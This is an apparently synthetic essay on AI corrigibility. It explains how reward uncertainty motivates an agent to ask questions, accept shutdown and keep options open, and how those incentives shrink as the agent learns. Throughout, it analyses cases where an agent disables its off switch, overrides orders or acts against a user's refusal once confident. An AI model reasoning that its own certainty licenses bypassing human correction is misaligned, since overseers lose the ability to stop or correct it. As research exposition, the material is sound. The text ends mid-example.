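# How caution that rests on reward uncertainty fades as an agent learns the reward

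## Why not knowing the reward makes an agent careful

An artificial agent has reward uncertainty when its job is to do what people want but it doesn't know exactly what that is. This interests AI safety researchers because it seems to give the agent its own reason to be cautious, by asking questions, waiting, and letting people stop it. But that reason depends on the agent's uncertainty, which shrinks as it learns from people.

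A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each step an agent can take or each outcome it can reach, with higher numbers for better ones. The agent picks the actions that it expects to bring the largest total. For most of the field's history the designer wrote the function down and the agent took it as given. People are not very good at writing it down. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, repeat a textbook case, a vacuum robot that earns reward for cleaning up dirt and whose best policy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again. Their alternative leaves the function blank. The robot has one fixed aim, to maximise the human's reward, and must work out from evidence what that reward is. (It should not take over the human's reward as its own. A robot that watches someone stumble towards the kettle in the morning should learn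 to bring coffee, not to want coffee.)

### Learning a reward from what people do

Suppose a household robot is clearing a study and finds a box of old papers. Throwing them out is worth +2 to the owner if they are clutter and −6 if they are keepsakes, and leaving them is worth 0. The robot has two candidate reward functions, one for each case. Its prior, the probabilities it assigns them before seeing any evidence, is 80% for clutter and 20% for keepsakes.

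Then the owner tidies up and puts the box on a shelf, although the bin is just as close. The robot uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about the reward. It multiplies the prior probability of each candidate reward function by the probability that the owner would have done this if that candidate were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The result is the reward posterior, the agent's probability distribution over possible reward functions given the evidence so far.

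The rule needs a model of how people choose. If owners never made mistakes, one glance at the shelf would settle the matter, which is too strong, since people do shelve rubbish. The usual model is the noisily rational human, who chooses better options more often but sometimes errs, and errs mostly where little is at stake. In the version that Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, use for a yes-or-no decision, a person lets an action worth U go ahead with probability

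1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)).

The parameter β sets how noisy the person's choices are. At β = 0 the person never errs, and at very large β they choose at random. The idea predates both papers. Ramachandran and Amir in 2007, and Ziebart and co-workers in 2008, had already built reward-learning methods that assumed people tend to choose higher-value options but don't always choose the best one.

With β = 2, the update on the shelved box comes out like this:

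| Candidate | Prior | Chance the owner shelves the box | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clutter | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.215 | 53% |
| Keepsakes | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.191 | 47% |

One ordinary action has more than doubled the probability of keepsakes. The size of the increase depends heavily on β. A robot that assumed β = 0.5 would raise the probability from 20% to 93%, while one that assumed β = 20 would raise it only to 23%. So how quickly an agent becomes confident about the reward depends partly on a modelling decision that somebody made in advance.

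A robot can learn less when it has more confidence in the human. In a grid navigation task, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied how much noise the robot expected from a human who was trying to teach it, and measured how much reward the robot lost compared with one that knew the true reward function. The loss was smallest at an intermediate noise level. A robot learns nothing from behavior it expects to be purely random, but if it expects perfection, many different rewards predict the same best path and the human has no way to signal which is right.

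Tidying is only one kind of evidence. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) use a single framework to treat demonstrations, comparisons between options, pushing the robot away and switching it off as choices that carry information about the reward.

### The assistance game

An assistance game is a cooperative game in which a human and an agent act in the same world and share one reward. It has a set of world states, a set of actions for each player, and a rule for how the world changes when they act. The reward R depends on the state, both players' actions, and a parameter θ from a set Θ of possible reward parameters. The game also has a prior over the starting state and θ, and a discount factor that makes later reward count for less. Both players know the prior, but only the human sees θ at the start. At each step, both see the state and each other's actions.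 A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximizes the expected total reward.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called this cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL. Fern and co-workers had published a similar model in 2014, the hidden-goal decision process, which treats the human as part of the environment. CIRL makes the human a player who shares the reward and therefore has a motive to teach the agent. There is always an optimal pair of policies that depends only on the current state and the agent's posterior over θ. The posterior holds everything from the history that the agent needs to know about the reward. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) (corrigible means allowing people to correct, redirect or shut the agent down) also tracks this posterior, updating it after every human action. It stresses that each update depends on the human's whole policy,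 because what a choice reveals depends on what the person would have chosen had they wanted something else.

In the simpler of two arrangements, the agent learns the reward first and acts afterwards. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a paperclip is worth θ, which lies between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then works alone and can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose the human makes two staples when θ is below 1/3, two paperclips when it is above 2/3, and one of each in between. After the robot sees two staples, its posterior for θ is uniform between 0 and 1/3. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that its best policy is to act as though θ were the mean, 1/6.

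Nothing goes wrong in that case, because 90 staples are the right choice for every θ below 1/3. In the middle case, after one of each, the mean is 1/2 and the robot makes 50 of each, for a reward of 50. If the true θ is 0.35, making 90 staples would have earned 58.5. The robot can represent this possibility but can't act on it, because it can no longer learn more about θ.

A human who knows how the robot learns will try to prevent this. When θ = 0.49, a human who considers only the value of their own two items makes two staples, worth 1.02, and a robot that expects this behaviour then makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, they lose 0.02 but get 50 from a robot that interprets the choice correctly. In the optimal solution, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92.

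In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that turned language models into assistants, learning also comes before acting. Developers fit a reward function to people's judgements of a model's answers, then train the model to score well on it. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) argues that RLHF does nothing to encourage a model to stay uncertain about a user's goals, and that training for highly rated single answers discourages clarifying questions. An agent in an assistance game instead learns while it acts, so it can plan to ask a question and choose its later steps based on the answer.

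Laidlaw and colleagues answered the objection that nobody could solve such games beyond toy size. Earlier work had fewer than 20 possible goals, while theirs had more than 10^400. They trained an assistant in the block-building game Minecraft to help build houses it had never seen. A simulated builder working alone finished about 71% of the house with 200 block placements and removals. With the assistant, it finished about 80% with 158. Digging out the foundation requires very little knowledge of the design, while adding the final decorations requires a lot. When the assistant built walls too tall and the human broke one block, the assistant inferred the right height and removed the other extra blocks.

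In the same experiments, a standard learning algorithm given the same task showed a less useful form of restraint. It mostly learned that placing and breaking blocks tended to be wrong, and it ended up building almost nothing, so it made few mistakes but gave no help.

### Three cautious behaviours

Better-grounded caution takes three forms here, and the box of papers shows why each is useful. Before the owner touched the box, the agent saw a 20% chance that the papers were keepsakes.

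The first form of caution is asking before acting. Throwing the box out without asking has an expected value of 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 6 = 0.4. That is better than leaving it, so a robot that could not ask would throw it out. If the robot asks and the owner answers correctly, it throws out clutter and spares keepsakes, for an expected value of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. Asking therefore adds 1.2, three times the value of the best action without it. With a noisily rational owner with β = 2, the gain from asking falls to about 0.7, because that owner sometimes refuses to part with clutter and very occasionally lets the robot throw out the letters, but asking is still clearly better.

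The same calculation gives the robot a reason to accept shutdown. Suppose the robot did not ask and is on its way to the bin when the owner reaches for its off switch. The owner would stop the robot 95% of the time if the papers were keepsakes and 27% of the time if they were clutter, the same probabilities as for the shelf, so the probability of keepsakes rises to 47%. Carrying on now has an expected value of about −1.8 and stopping has a value of 0, so the robot serves the owner better by letting the switch work. (This leaves out the value of any other chores it could have done that afternoon.) A robot that was certain the papers were clutter would calculate that carrying on was better, because it would conclude that the owner was reaching for the switch by mistake.

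The third behaviour is avoiding steps that close off options. Suppose the owner is now out until evening and the rubbish lorry comes at noon. Moving the box into the hall causes 0.5 worth of inconvenience, but it leaves both outcomes open until the robot can ask. Its expected value is 1.6 − 0.5 = 1.1, against 0.4 for putting the box in the bin. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, study agents that will learn the true reward only later. They prove that the best policy until then balances the reward that looks good on average against the ability to pursue many possible rewards once the true one is known. A driver waiting for a fare does the same by parking within reach of several likely customers.

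The robot asks, stops and waits because it estimates that each of these raises the expected reward. It doesn't need to value obedience or a clear conscience, or to care about its owner's feelings about letters beyond their part in the reward.

### Why uncertainty alone is not enough

The robot is cautious only because it can learn the owner's answer. If it can never ask and will never find out, throwing the box out is worth 0.4 on average and leaving it on the floor is worth 0, so the robot throws it out, even though there is still a 20% chance that it holds keepsakes. The robot behaves exactly like one that is certain that throwing the papers out is worth 0.4. In general, an agent that can learn nothing more about its reward can replace the whole distribution over rewards with its average and do just as well.

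Averaging can still produce a kind of restraint. At 47% keepsakes, the average is negative and the robot leaves the box alone. But the robot has made that decision itself, and it would make the opposite one if the average were positive.

The robot also has to get its information from someone whose answers reflect what they want. If the owner answered by tossing a coin, the robot would learn nothing about what the owner wants. Asking would then have an expected value of 0.2, half that of going ahead, so the robot would not ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute the incentive to defer to the combination of uncertainty about what the person wants and the assumption that the person is effective at choosing in line with it.

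Each useful answer narrows the agent's posterior onto one reward function, or a small set of them, a process called concentration. Suppose that after months in the house the robot puts the chance that a given box holds keepsakes at 5%. If the owner answers reliably, the value of asking is 0.3, and at 1% it is 0.06. If each interruption lowers the owner's reward by 0.1, the robot will stop asking when the chance is somewhere below 2%.

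If the papers are clutter, the robot has served its user well. But the 1% is the robot's own estimate, and it comes from a prior and a model of human choice that may both be wrong, or from months of experience with boxes unlike this one. The remaining questions are what happens to asking, stopping and keeping options open as the posterior concentrates, and whether anything can sustain these behaviors in an agent that is certain but mistaken.

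## How the reason to defer shrinks as the posterior narrows

The robot with the box of papers gained from asking because the owner knew something it didn't. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this situation as a game simple enough to solve by hand, and the solution gives the exact size of the robot's incentive to let a person decide.

The game has a human, a robot and one action that the robot could take. The action is worth U to the human. The human knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first. It can act straight away and bypass the human, for instance by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off. Or it can announce the action and wait, and the human then either lets it proceed or switches it off. Both players receive the same payoff:

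| Robot's move | Human would switch it off | Human would let it proceed |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Wait | 0 | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Let π(U) be the probability that the human lets an action worth U go ahead. The deference incentive, Δ, is the expected gain from letting the human decide, compared with the robot's best option without asking:

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

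E is the average over the robot's current beliefs. If Δ is positive, the robot waits. If Δ is negative, the robot acts at once when E[U] is positive and switches itself off when E[U] is negative.

The robot has no reason to wait for a human whose choice doesn't depend on U, such as one who decides by tossing a coin. If the action goes ahead with a fixed probability p whether it is good or bad, waiting is worth p × E[U]. This is never more than the larger of E[U], the value of acting immediately, and 0, the value of switching off.

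### A human who never errs

Start with a perfectly rational human, who allows every action with U above 0 and stops every action with U below 0. Split the robot's expectation into two parts. G is the expected benefit, counting only the cases in which the action is good and weighting each by its probability. L is the expected harm, counted in the same way over the cases in which it is bad. Acting at once brings G − L. Waiting brings G, because the human blocks all the harm and none of the benefit. So

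Δ = G − max(G − L, 0) = min(G, L).

Neither G nor L can be negative, so waiting is never worse than the alternatives. If the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad, G and L are both positive and waiting is strictly best. This is the first theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. For the box of papers, G is 1.6 and L is 1.2, so Δ is 1.2, the same gain as before.

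The theorem is closely related to a result about information that the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. Suppose a decision-maker can look at some evidence before choosing, and looking doesn't lower the value of any action. For each possible piece of evidence, take the expected value of the best action given that evidence, then average these values, weighting each by the probability of its evidence. The average is never lower than the expected value of the best action chosen without looking, because someone who has looked can still choose what they would have chosen anyway. Looking has a positive value only if some possible piece of evidence would change the choice.

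That last condition explains why the incentive to defer fades. When a robot is nearly sure what the answer will be, it doesn't expect the answer to change what it does.

Good's theorem also implies that learning about U cannot, on average, increase the robot's incentive to defer. Suppose the robot is about to receive evidence about U from another source, such as watching the owner tidy. Averaged over everything it might see, the value of waiting for the human's decision stays the same, because the human already knows U and will decide the same way regardless. The average value of the robot's own best choice cannot fall, because the robot will choose with more information. Δ is the first value minus the second, so on average it falls or stays the same. This holds for any prior, and for an error-prone human too, so long as the human's choice depends only on U.

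A single observation can still increase Δ. If weak evidence raises the chance that the box holds keepsakes from 20% to 25%, the expected value of throwing it out falls to 0. The robot is then indifferent between throwing the box out and leaving it, and Δ, the gain from asking, rises from 1.2 to 1.5.

### How fast the incentive falls

Δ shrinks when uncertainty narrows, but also when the average lies further from zero, even if the uncertainty is as wide as before. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, illustrates the second case with an example adapted from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. An assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its user, Alice. If it thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to lie anywhere between −40 and 60, booking outright is worth 10 and deferring is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90, which is just as wide, booking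 is worth 40 and deferring is worth 40.5. The incentive to defer drops from 8 to 0.5 because the assistant is now 90% sure that Alice wants the room.

The second theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues puts both effects into one formula. It assumes that the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For a normal distribution, a standard identity gives

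E[Uπ(U)] = μE[π(U)] + σ²E[π′(U)],

where π′ is the slope of π, the rate at which the human becomes more likely to allow the action as its value rises. Take the case where μ is positive, so that the robot's best option without asking is to act, for an expected μ. Subtracting μ leaves σ²E[π′(U)] minus μ times the probability that the human switches the robot off. When μ is negative, the robot's best guess is to do nothing, and the human overrides it by letting the action proceed. If "correction" means overriding the robot's best guess in either direction, then in both cases

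Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(correction).

The term on the right is the loss corrections would cause if they came at random. The term on the left is the benefit they bring because they follow the human's preferences. It is weighted by σ², the variance of the robot's belief, so this benefit shrinks as the robot learns.

To see how quickly this happens, suppose a household robot is deciding whether to prune its owner's apple tree. Its prior for U, the value of pruning, is normal with mean 1 and variance 4. It takes noisy readings of U, each with noise variance 4, and they happen to average 1, so its mean stays at 1. After n readings, its posterior variance is 4/(1 + n). The owner is perfectly rational, so π jumps from 0 to 1 at U = 0, and E[π′(U)] is the height of the robot's posterior density at 0.

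| Readings | σ | Chance that pruning is harmful | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 31% | 0.396 |
| 3 | 1 | 16% | 0.083 |
| 15 | 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.0042 |
| 63 | 0.25 | 0.003% | 0.0000018 |

The standard deviation falls by a factor of 8 from the first row to the last, while Δ falls by a factor of about 220,000. Δ falls faster because only the tail of the bell curve below zero gives the robot a reason to ask, and that tail shrinks much faster than the curve narrows.

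Δ is still positive in the last row, as the first theorem guarantees. But the theorem assumes that asking doesn't reduce the reward, and a question takes up at least a little of someone's time. Suppose each question reduces the reward by 0.01. After 10 readings Δ is 0.0122 and the robot asks. After 11 it is 0.0098 and the robot prunes without asking, even though it still assigns a 4% chance to the owner saying no. If each question reduced the reward by only 0.0001, the robot would still stop asking after 37 readings.

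Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, prove the limiting case in a version of the game where the robot learns the human's utility from stated preferences. If sending messages carries any penalty and the robot has no uncertainty left, deferring is never optimal, even when the human is perfectly rational. They advise people who value the off switch to avoid penalising communication with the robot. This would keep the threshold low, but it could not stop Δ from falling towards it.

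Given its beliefs, the robot is right to stop asking. After 11 readings, it puts the expected harm from pruning without asking at 0.0098, which is less than the loss from asking a question. But as with the box of papers, this estimate rests on the robot's own beliefs, which may be wrong.

### A human who sometimes errs

With a rational human, Δ falls towards zero and stops there. With a fallible one it goes through zero and out the other side.

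If the robot is certain of U, the definition reduces to Δ = π(U)U − max(U, 0). For a good action this is −U(1 − π(U)), the expected loss from the human wrongly stopping it. For a bad action it is Uπ(U), which is also negative and is the expected harm from the human wrongly allowing it. (The formula printed in the paper swaps these two cases, which would make Δ positive for a human who errs.) So a robot that is certain of the reward is at best indifferent to leaving the decision to the human, and it has a reason not to if the human might err.

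The noisily rational human with β = 1 allows an action worth 1 with a probability of about 73%. Once the robot is certain that U = 1, Δ is about −0.27, so the robot would give up as much as 0.27 of reward to get around the human. At the four stages of learning in the table, Δ is about 0.21, −0.13, −0.23 and −0.26.

The incentive to wait therefore changes sign early. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plot the boundary between waiting and not waiting, which lies exactly at σ² = 2β|μ| for a normal belief and a noisily rational human. At that variance, a refusal is as likely to prevent a harm of any given size as to block a benefit of the same size, so the two cancel. In the apple-tree example the boundary is a variance of 2, which the robot reaches after one reading. After the second, it prefers to prune without asking, although it still puts the chance of harm at 19%. The robot would stop deferring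 sooner if its owner were noisier.

Less deference is sometimes desirable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the passenger's judgement is poor, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. But the formula gives the same result for an equally confident car that has the wrong destination and underestimates the judgement of its adult passenger.

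A robot can also lose its uncertainty without learning much. Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which a human with a randomly drawn utility function sent a robot 30 noisy preferences. Three versions of the robot worked out a probability distribution over utility functions, either by sampling or by a quicker approximation. A fourth kept only the single most probable function, as an ordinary neural network trained on the same data would. The three that kept a distribution made similar decisions and deferred in some of the runs. The fourth never deferred, even though it had received the same 30 preferences. So the size of Δ depends on the uncertainty that a system represents and uses when it acts, which can be far less than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the opposite error, having more uncertainty than the evidence supports, makes a robot less useful.

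### The assumptions behind the theorem

Neth argues that too much has to be true before an agent will always defer. One assumption is that the agent maximises expected utility. An agent whose decision theory gives extra weight to the worst outcomes can prefer not to look at free evidence, because the evidence might mislead it. Another assumption is that the agent is certain it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general (Neth cites a proof that it is NP-hard), so a real agent will approximate it, and a sophisticated one will know that it does. Neth argues that any positive chance of updating wrongly creates some situation in which the best choice is to refuse information.

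The theorem's third assumption, that the agent learns what the person actually prefers, is the most serious problem because it fails in ordinary life. People mishear, change the subject, lie, and deceive themselves. In the earlier example, Alice is 90% likely to want the hotel. If her answer is the opposite of what she wants with probability ε, deferring is worth 40.5 − 41ε, while booking outright is still worth 40. Once ε passes about 1.2%, the assistant books without asking.

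At ε = 2%, the assistant satisfies every condition of Good's theorem, so it has no reason to avoid hearing Alice's answer. But if she says no, it would book the room anyway. Booking would still have a positive expected value, because a "no" is more likely than usual to be a mistake when the assistant was so sure of a "yes", and because a needless refusal would lose so much value. Good's theorem gives the assistant no reason to defer, which would mean letting Alice's answer decide whether it books.

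An agent also tolerates less human error as its posterior narrows. If every answer has the same chance of being wrong, an agent whose best guess is to act will defer only while that chance is below L/(G + L). For the box of papers at the start, with a 20% chance of keepsakes, the limit is 43%, so the robot would defer even to an owner who is wrong 40% of the time. The limit falls to 14% when the chance of keepsakes is 5%, and to 3% when it is 1%, even if the owner is as reliable as before.

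One reply to Neth is that people sometimes give misleading answers, so an agent is sensible to allow for them, and it would be odd to want it to obey an instruction that is probably a mistake. Neth accepts this where the agent's prior is reasonable. But the off-switch game was attractive because designers cannot write down the right reward function, and deference was supposed to make that unnecessary. If deference depends on the prior, designers must get the prior right instead, which is presumably just as hard. A second reply is that failures to defer might be very rare. Neth answers that a single failure could be too many if the action is irreversible, and that misleading signals are too common to assume that failures would be rare.

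I find that first answer the stronger of the two.

In the hotel example, an assistant with an accurate prior loses almost nothing by not asking, because deferring could add at most 0.5 to an expected value of 40. Almost all the danger comes from cases where the assistant's 90% confidence is unjustified.

Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, test a similar list of assumptions: that the human is rational, that feedback is free, and that the game lasts a single round. In a longer game, being switched off also deprives the robot of later chances to learn and act.

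An agent that is certain of the reward can still have a reason to defer, because Δ measures only the value of a human's knowledge of the reward. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that such an agent may expect to make mistakes in carrying out its objective, and may expect its overseers to catch some of them. Suppose the robot is certain that the owner wants the clutter gone, but knows that it picks up the wrong box one time in fifty. It still gains from letting the owner look before the box goes in the bin. This reason to accept oversight lasts only as long as the agent believes that it makes mistakes and that people notice them. *The Veto Variable* counts an agent as "settled" only once it has stopped expecting people to help, either with knowledge of the reward or by catching its mistakes.

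### When each side knows something the other does not

In the original game, the human knows U and everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. In their version, the human and the assistant each see part of the situation but still share one payoff. The human is rational, and asking does not reduce the payoff.

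In their main example, a user wants to delete some files. The user's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, with equal probability, and only the user knows which. The assistant has obtained some code that is equally likely to be legacy or modern, and only the assistant knows which. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

| User's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
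| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, the user learns nothing about the code from being asked. The user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an expected payoff of 1. The pair do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The user then knows that a request means modern code, and the expected payoff rises to 1.75. In the best joint plan, the assistant therefore sometimes bypasses a perfectly rational human, because asking selectively is its only way to convey what it knows. If it could tell the user which code it had, it could defer every time and the payoff would be 2.

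Garber and colleagues prove that an optimal plan exists in which the assistant always defers if its information adds nothing to the human's. They also prove that one exists in which the assistant never defers if the human's information adds nothing to its own. An agent that learns the reward in the original game moves from the first case to the second, since at the start only the human knows U and at the end both do.

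Between the extremes, deference can rise or fall. In a variant of the file game, there are three versions of the operating system, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0. When the user can see only the first digit, the assistant always waits under the best plan, for a payoff of 1. When the user can see the full version number, the assistant defers less under the best plan, running one of the two types of code without asking, and the payoff rises to 4/3. Garber and colleagues also construct a game in which an assistant with less information defers less, and others in which adding one message to those the assistant can send changes it from always deferring to almost never deferring.

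These effects don't all depend on clever coordination. The results about better-informed humans and worse-informed assistants hold even when the human ignores what the assistant's request might imply. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise outside constructed examples. The simple picture of decay, in which Δ falls on average as the agent learns about U, therefore holds only when the human has nothing to learn from the agent. When both have private knowledge, a designer can't count on restoring deference by withholding information from the agent or by briefing the human better.

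Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond ask, in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, whether agents that would each accept oversight alone still do so together. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) bases deference on separate utilities for staying correctable, ranked above the task, rather than on uncertainty. It proves that a small set of these utilities is enough in an adapted version of the partially observable off-switch game.

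### Keeping options open until the reward arrives

Asking a person what to do and accepting shutdown both let that person decide now, while keeping options open relies on information that will come later. This makes keeping options open an inherently temporary form of caution.

In the delayed specification games of Turner and colleagues, the human reveals the true reward at some step t. Until then, the agent has only its distribution over rewards, and it cannot change when the reveal happens. After that, it follows the best policy for the revealed reward. The value of the agent's behaviour before the reveal therefore has two parts. The first is the reward it collects along the way, averaged over the candidate rewards. The second is the best result it could achieve from the state it has reached by step t, calculated for each candidate and then averaged.

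If the agent won't learn the reward for a very long time, its ability to satisfy whichever reward turns out to be true counts for almost nothing, and it is in the same position as the robot that can never ask. If it has the same probability p of learning the reward at every step, its best policy maximises a blend, with weight 1 − p on the average reward and weight p on that ability. A narrowing posterior also removes the incentive to keep options open, because once only one candidate reward is left, the agent has no others to stay ready for and can close every option that this one doesn't need.

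Turner and colleagues measured the benefit of keeping options open in two small grid worlds. In one, an agent heading for a goal could push a crate into a corner, where nobody could retrieve it. In the other, it could bump into a person walking back and forth. They compared an agent that pursued only the goal with one that also paid a penalty for changing its ability to earn other, randomly generated rewards. At step 10 of 20, they revealed a new reward to each agent. Over 1,000 random rewards, the agent with the penalty did better on 78% in the crate world but on only 49% in the other, a difference Turner and colleagues could not explain. When the revealed reward punished the side effect, that agent did much better in both worlds, and when the revealed reward was the exact opposite, it did only slightly worse. Neither agent reasoned about its own uncertainty, so the experiment shows the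 benefit of keeping options open but does not test whether caution fades as an agent learns the reward.

Keeping options open can also conflict with deference. An agent that is switched off has no options left, and Turner and colleagues warn that an agent that protects its ability to pursue many goals may prevent people from correcting it. Their model avoids this problem because the announcement always reaches the agent.

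In the example of the box of papers, the time limit gets shorter as the posterior narrows. Suppose the owner can answer later, and leaving the box in the hall, where it is in the way, lowers the reward by 0.1 an hour. If the chance of keepsakes is 20%, it is worth keeping the box for up to 12 hours to find out. At 5% the limit is three hours. At 1% it is 36 minutes, so if the owner is due back in an hour, the robot throws the box away.

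## Obedience in a robot that learns from the orders it is given

The off-switch game takes the robot's uncertainty about the reward as given and does not model how it arose. In practice, a robot would learn much of what it knows about the reward from the orders people give it. Each order is evidence about the reward, so a robot that has heard many orders may come to trust the pattern in them over the latest one. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) work out how far obedience falls as a robot learns this way, and whether its owner gains or loses as a result.

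### Orders as evidence

The model is called a supervision POMDP. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a decision problem in which the agent can't see everything that matters. Here, the robot can't see the reward parameters θ. At each step the human, who knows θ, orders an action, and the robot sees the order and then chooses which action to take. The two share one reward, as in an assistance game, but here the human acts only by giving orders and doesn't adjust them to teach the robot.

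The reward is a weighted sum. Each action a in state s has a list of features φ(s, a), such as how warm it makes a room and how much electricity it uses, and θ holds the weight the human puts on each feature:

R(s, a) = θ · φ(s, a).

The human is noisily rational and orders action a with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a; θ)/β), where Q is the total reward from taking a now and acting optimally afterwards. For most of the analysis, Milli and colleagues assume the robot's action does not affect the next state. Q is then just the immediate reward, and the robot has no reason to experiment.

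Obedience, O, is the probability that the robot follows the order at a given step. The autonomy advantage, A, is the expected extra reward the robot earns by acting on its own estimate rather than following the order:

A = E[R(s, robot's action) − R(s, ordered action)].

A blindly obedient robot has O = 1 and A = 0. Whenever a robot obeys, the difference inside the brackets is zero, so a robot with a positive A must sometimes disobey.

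The deference incentive Δ compares letting the human decide with acting before the human has spoken. In the supervision model, the robot has already heard the order without losing any reward and only has to decide whether to follow it, so A is not Δ with its sign reversed.

### Why the best robot sometimes disobeys

Because the reward is a weighted sum, the best robot acts as though θ equaled its posterior mean, as in the paperclip example. It can always choose the ordered action, so its expected reward is never lower than a blindly obedient robot's. A is therefore at least zero at every step, and it stays at zero only if the robot always obeys.

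Suppose that a robot acts on an estimate of θ that converges to the truth. Once the estimate is close enough to rank the actions correctly, the robot takes the best action whatever the human ordered. (If several actions tie for best and the human ordered one of them, assume the robot picks that one.) The chance that the estimate is still too far off shrinks to zero, and since rewards are bounded, so does the expected loss from such errors. Obedience therefore falls to the rate at which the human's orders are optimal, and A rises to the amount that the human loses by erring.

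In a small example, a heating robot sets a bedroom to warm or cool each night. The owner always sleeps better at one particular setting, which is worth +1, and the other is worth −1. The robot starts with no information about which setting is better. With β = 2, the owner orders the better setting 73% of the time. Every order is equally strong evidence, so the robot does best by following the majority of the orders so far, including tonight's.

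| Night | Obedience | A | Share of overrides that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 | – |
| 3 | 80.3% | 0.18 | 27% |
| 5 | 76.5% | 0.29 | 19% |
| 11 | 73.8% | 0.44 | 8% |
| 21 | 73.2% | 0.51 | 2% |
| Limit | 73.1% | 0.54 | 0% |

Most of the fall in obedience comes in the first five nights, when the robot still knows little. On the third night, it overrides the owner if the first two orders agreed and the third is different. More than a quarter of those overrides give the owner the worse setting. By night 21, the robot overrides only slightly more often than on night 11, but it is almost always right.

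The best robot always obeys if and only if the human is rational. If the human never errs, the robot can rule out every θ for which any order so far would have been a mistake. The current order is best for every θ that remains, so it is also best for their average, and the robot obeys. Conversely, if the robot always obeys, A is always zero. Since A converges to what the human loses by erring, that loss must be zero. The converse assumes that the prior gives the true θ some probability and that the human's way of choosing doesn't change over time.

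### The first order

A full posterior takes a lot of computation in complex environments, so a designer may use a single estimate of θ instead. The maximum-likelihood estimate (MLE) is the θ that makes the orders so far most probable, ignoring the prior. The maximum-a-posteriori estimate (MAP) is the most probable θ given both the orders and the prior. With enough orders, robots that use either estimate behave like the best robot, though they can behave differently at the start.

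Suppose, for example, that the owner orders the robot to keep the box of papers. With β = 2, the probability of that order is 0.95 if the papers are keepsakes and 0.27 if they are clutter. The posterior is therefore 47% keepsakes and 53% clutter, the same as after the owner shelved the box.

| Robot | What it goes by | Keeps the box? | Prior chance of keepsakes it needs in order to obey |
|---|---|---|---|
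| MLE | 0.95 is more than 0.27, so keepsakes | Yes | Any |
| Posterior mean | Throwing it out is worth about −1.8 | Yes | Above 9% |
| MAP | 53% is more than 47%, so clutter | No | Above 22% |

The MAP robot throws the box out because clutter is slightly more likely than keepsakes, and it ignores that throwing out keepsakes would do three times as much harm as keeping clutter. The posterior-mean robot takes the difference in harm into account, but it too would disobey if it had started out nearly sure that the box held clutter.

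Milli and colleagues prove that if any robot acting on an estimate of θ follows the first order, the MLE robot does too. If an order is best for some θ, multiplying that θ by larger and larger numbers makes the probability that a noisily rational human would give the order approach 1 without reaching it. The likelihood therefore has no maximum unless the size of θ is limited. With a generous limit, the maximum-likelihood estimate makes the order more than 50% likely. The most likely order under any θ is also the best action under it, so the robot obeys. Milli and colleagues describe this as giving people the "benefit of the doubt".

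The MLE robot obeys because a single order is all the data it has, and it fits that order as closely as it can. This obedience differs from the caution in the off-switch game. Like the robot that never deferred in the simulations of Benavoli and co-workers, the MLE robot does not represent how unsure it is, so it would have no reason to ask a question.

Another strength of the MLE robot is that a wrong value of β doesn't change its choices, as long as its estimate of θ stays clear of the size limit. The orders' probabilities depend only on θ/β, so a robot that assumes people are twice as noisy as they are gets an estimate of θ that is twice as large and ranks every action in the same order. But if the posterior-mean robot assumed β = 20 in the box example, it would give keepsakes a probability of only 23% and throw the box out against orders.

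But getting β right is only a small part of modelling people. When Laidlaw and colleagues compared models of how people build in Minecraft, one that approximated noisy rationality predicted real players' actions far worse than models that imitated recorded play. Its cross-entropy, a measure of prediction error, was about 12, compared with about 2 for the imitation models. The theorem covers cases where the robot assumes the wrong amount of noise, but not cases where people's errors follow some other pattern.

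Some orders get no benefit of the doubt from any of these robots. Milli and colleagues give an example with two features and three actions:

| Action | Features | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (−1, −1) | −(θ₁ + θ₂) |
| a₂ | (0, 0) | 0 |
| a₃ | (1, 1) | θ₁ + θ₂ |

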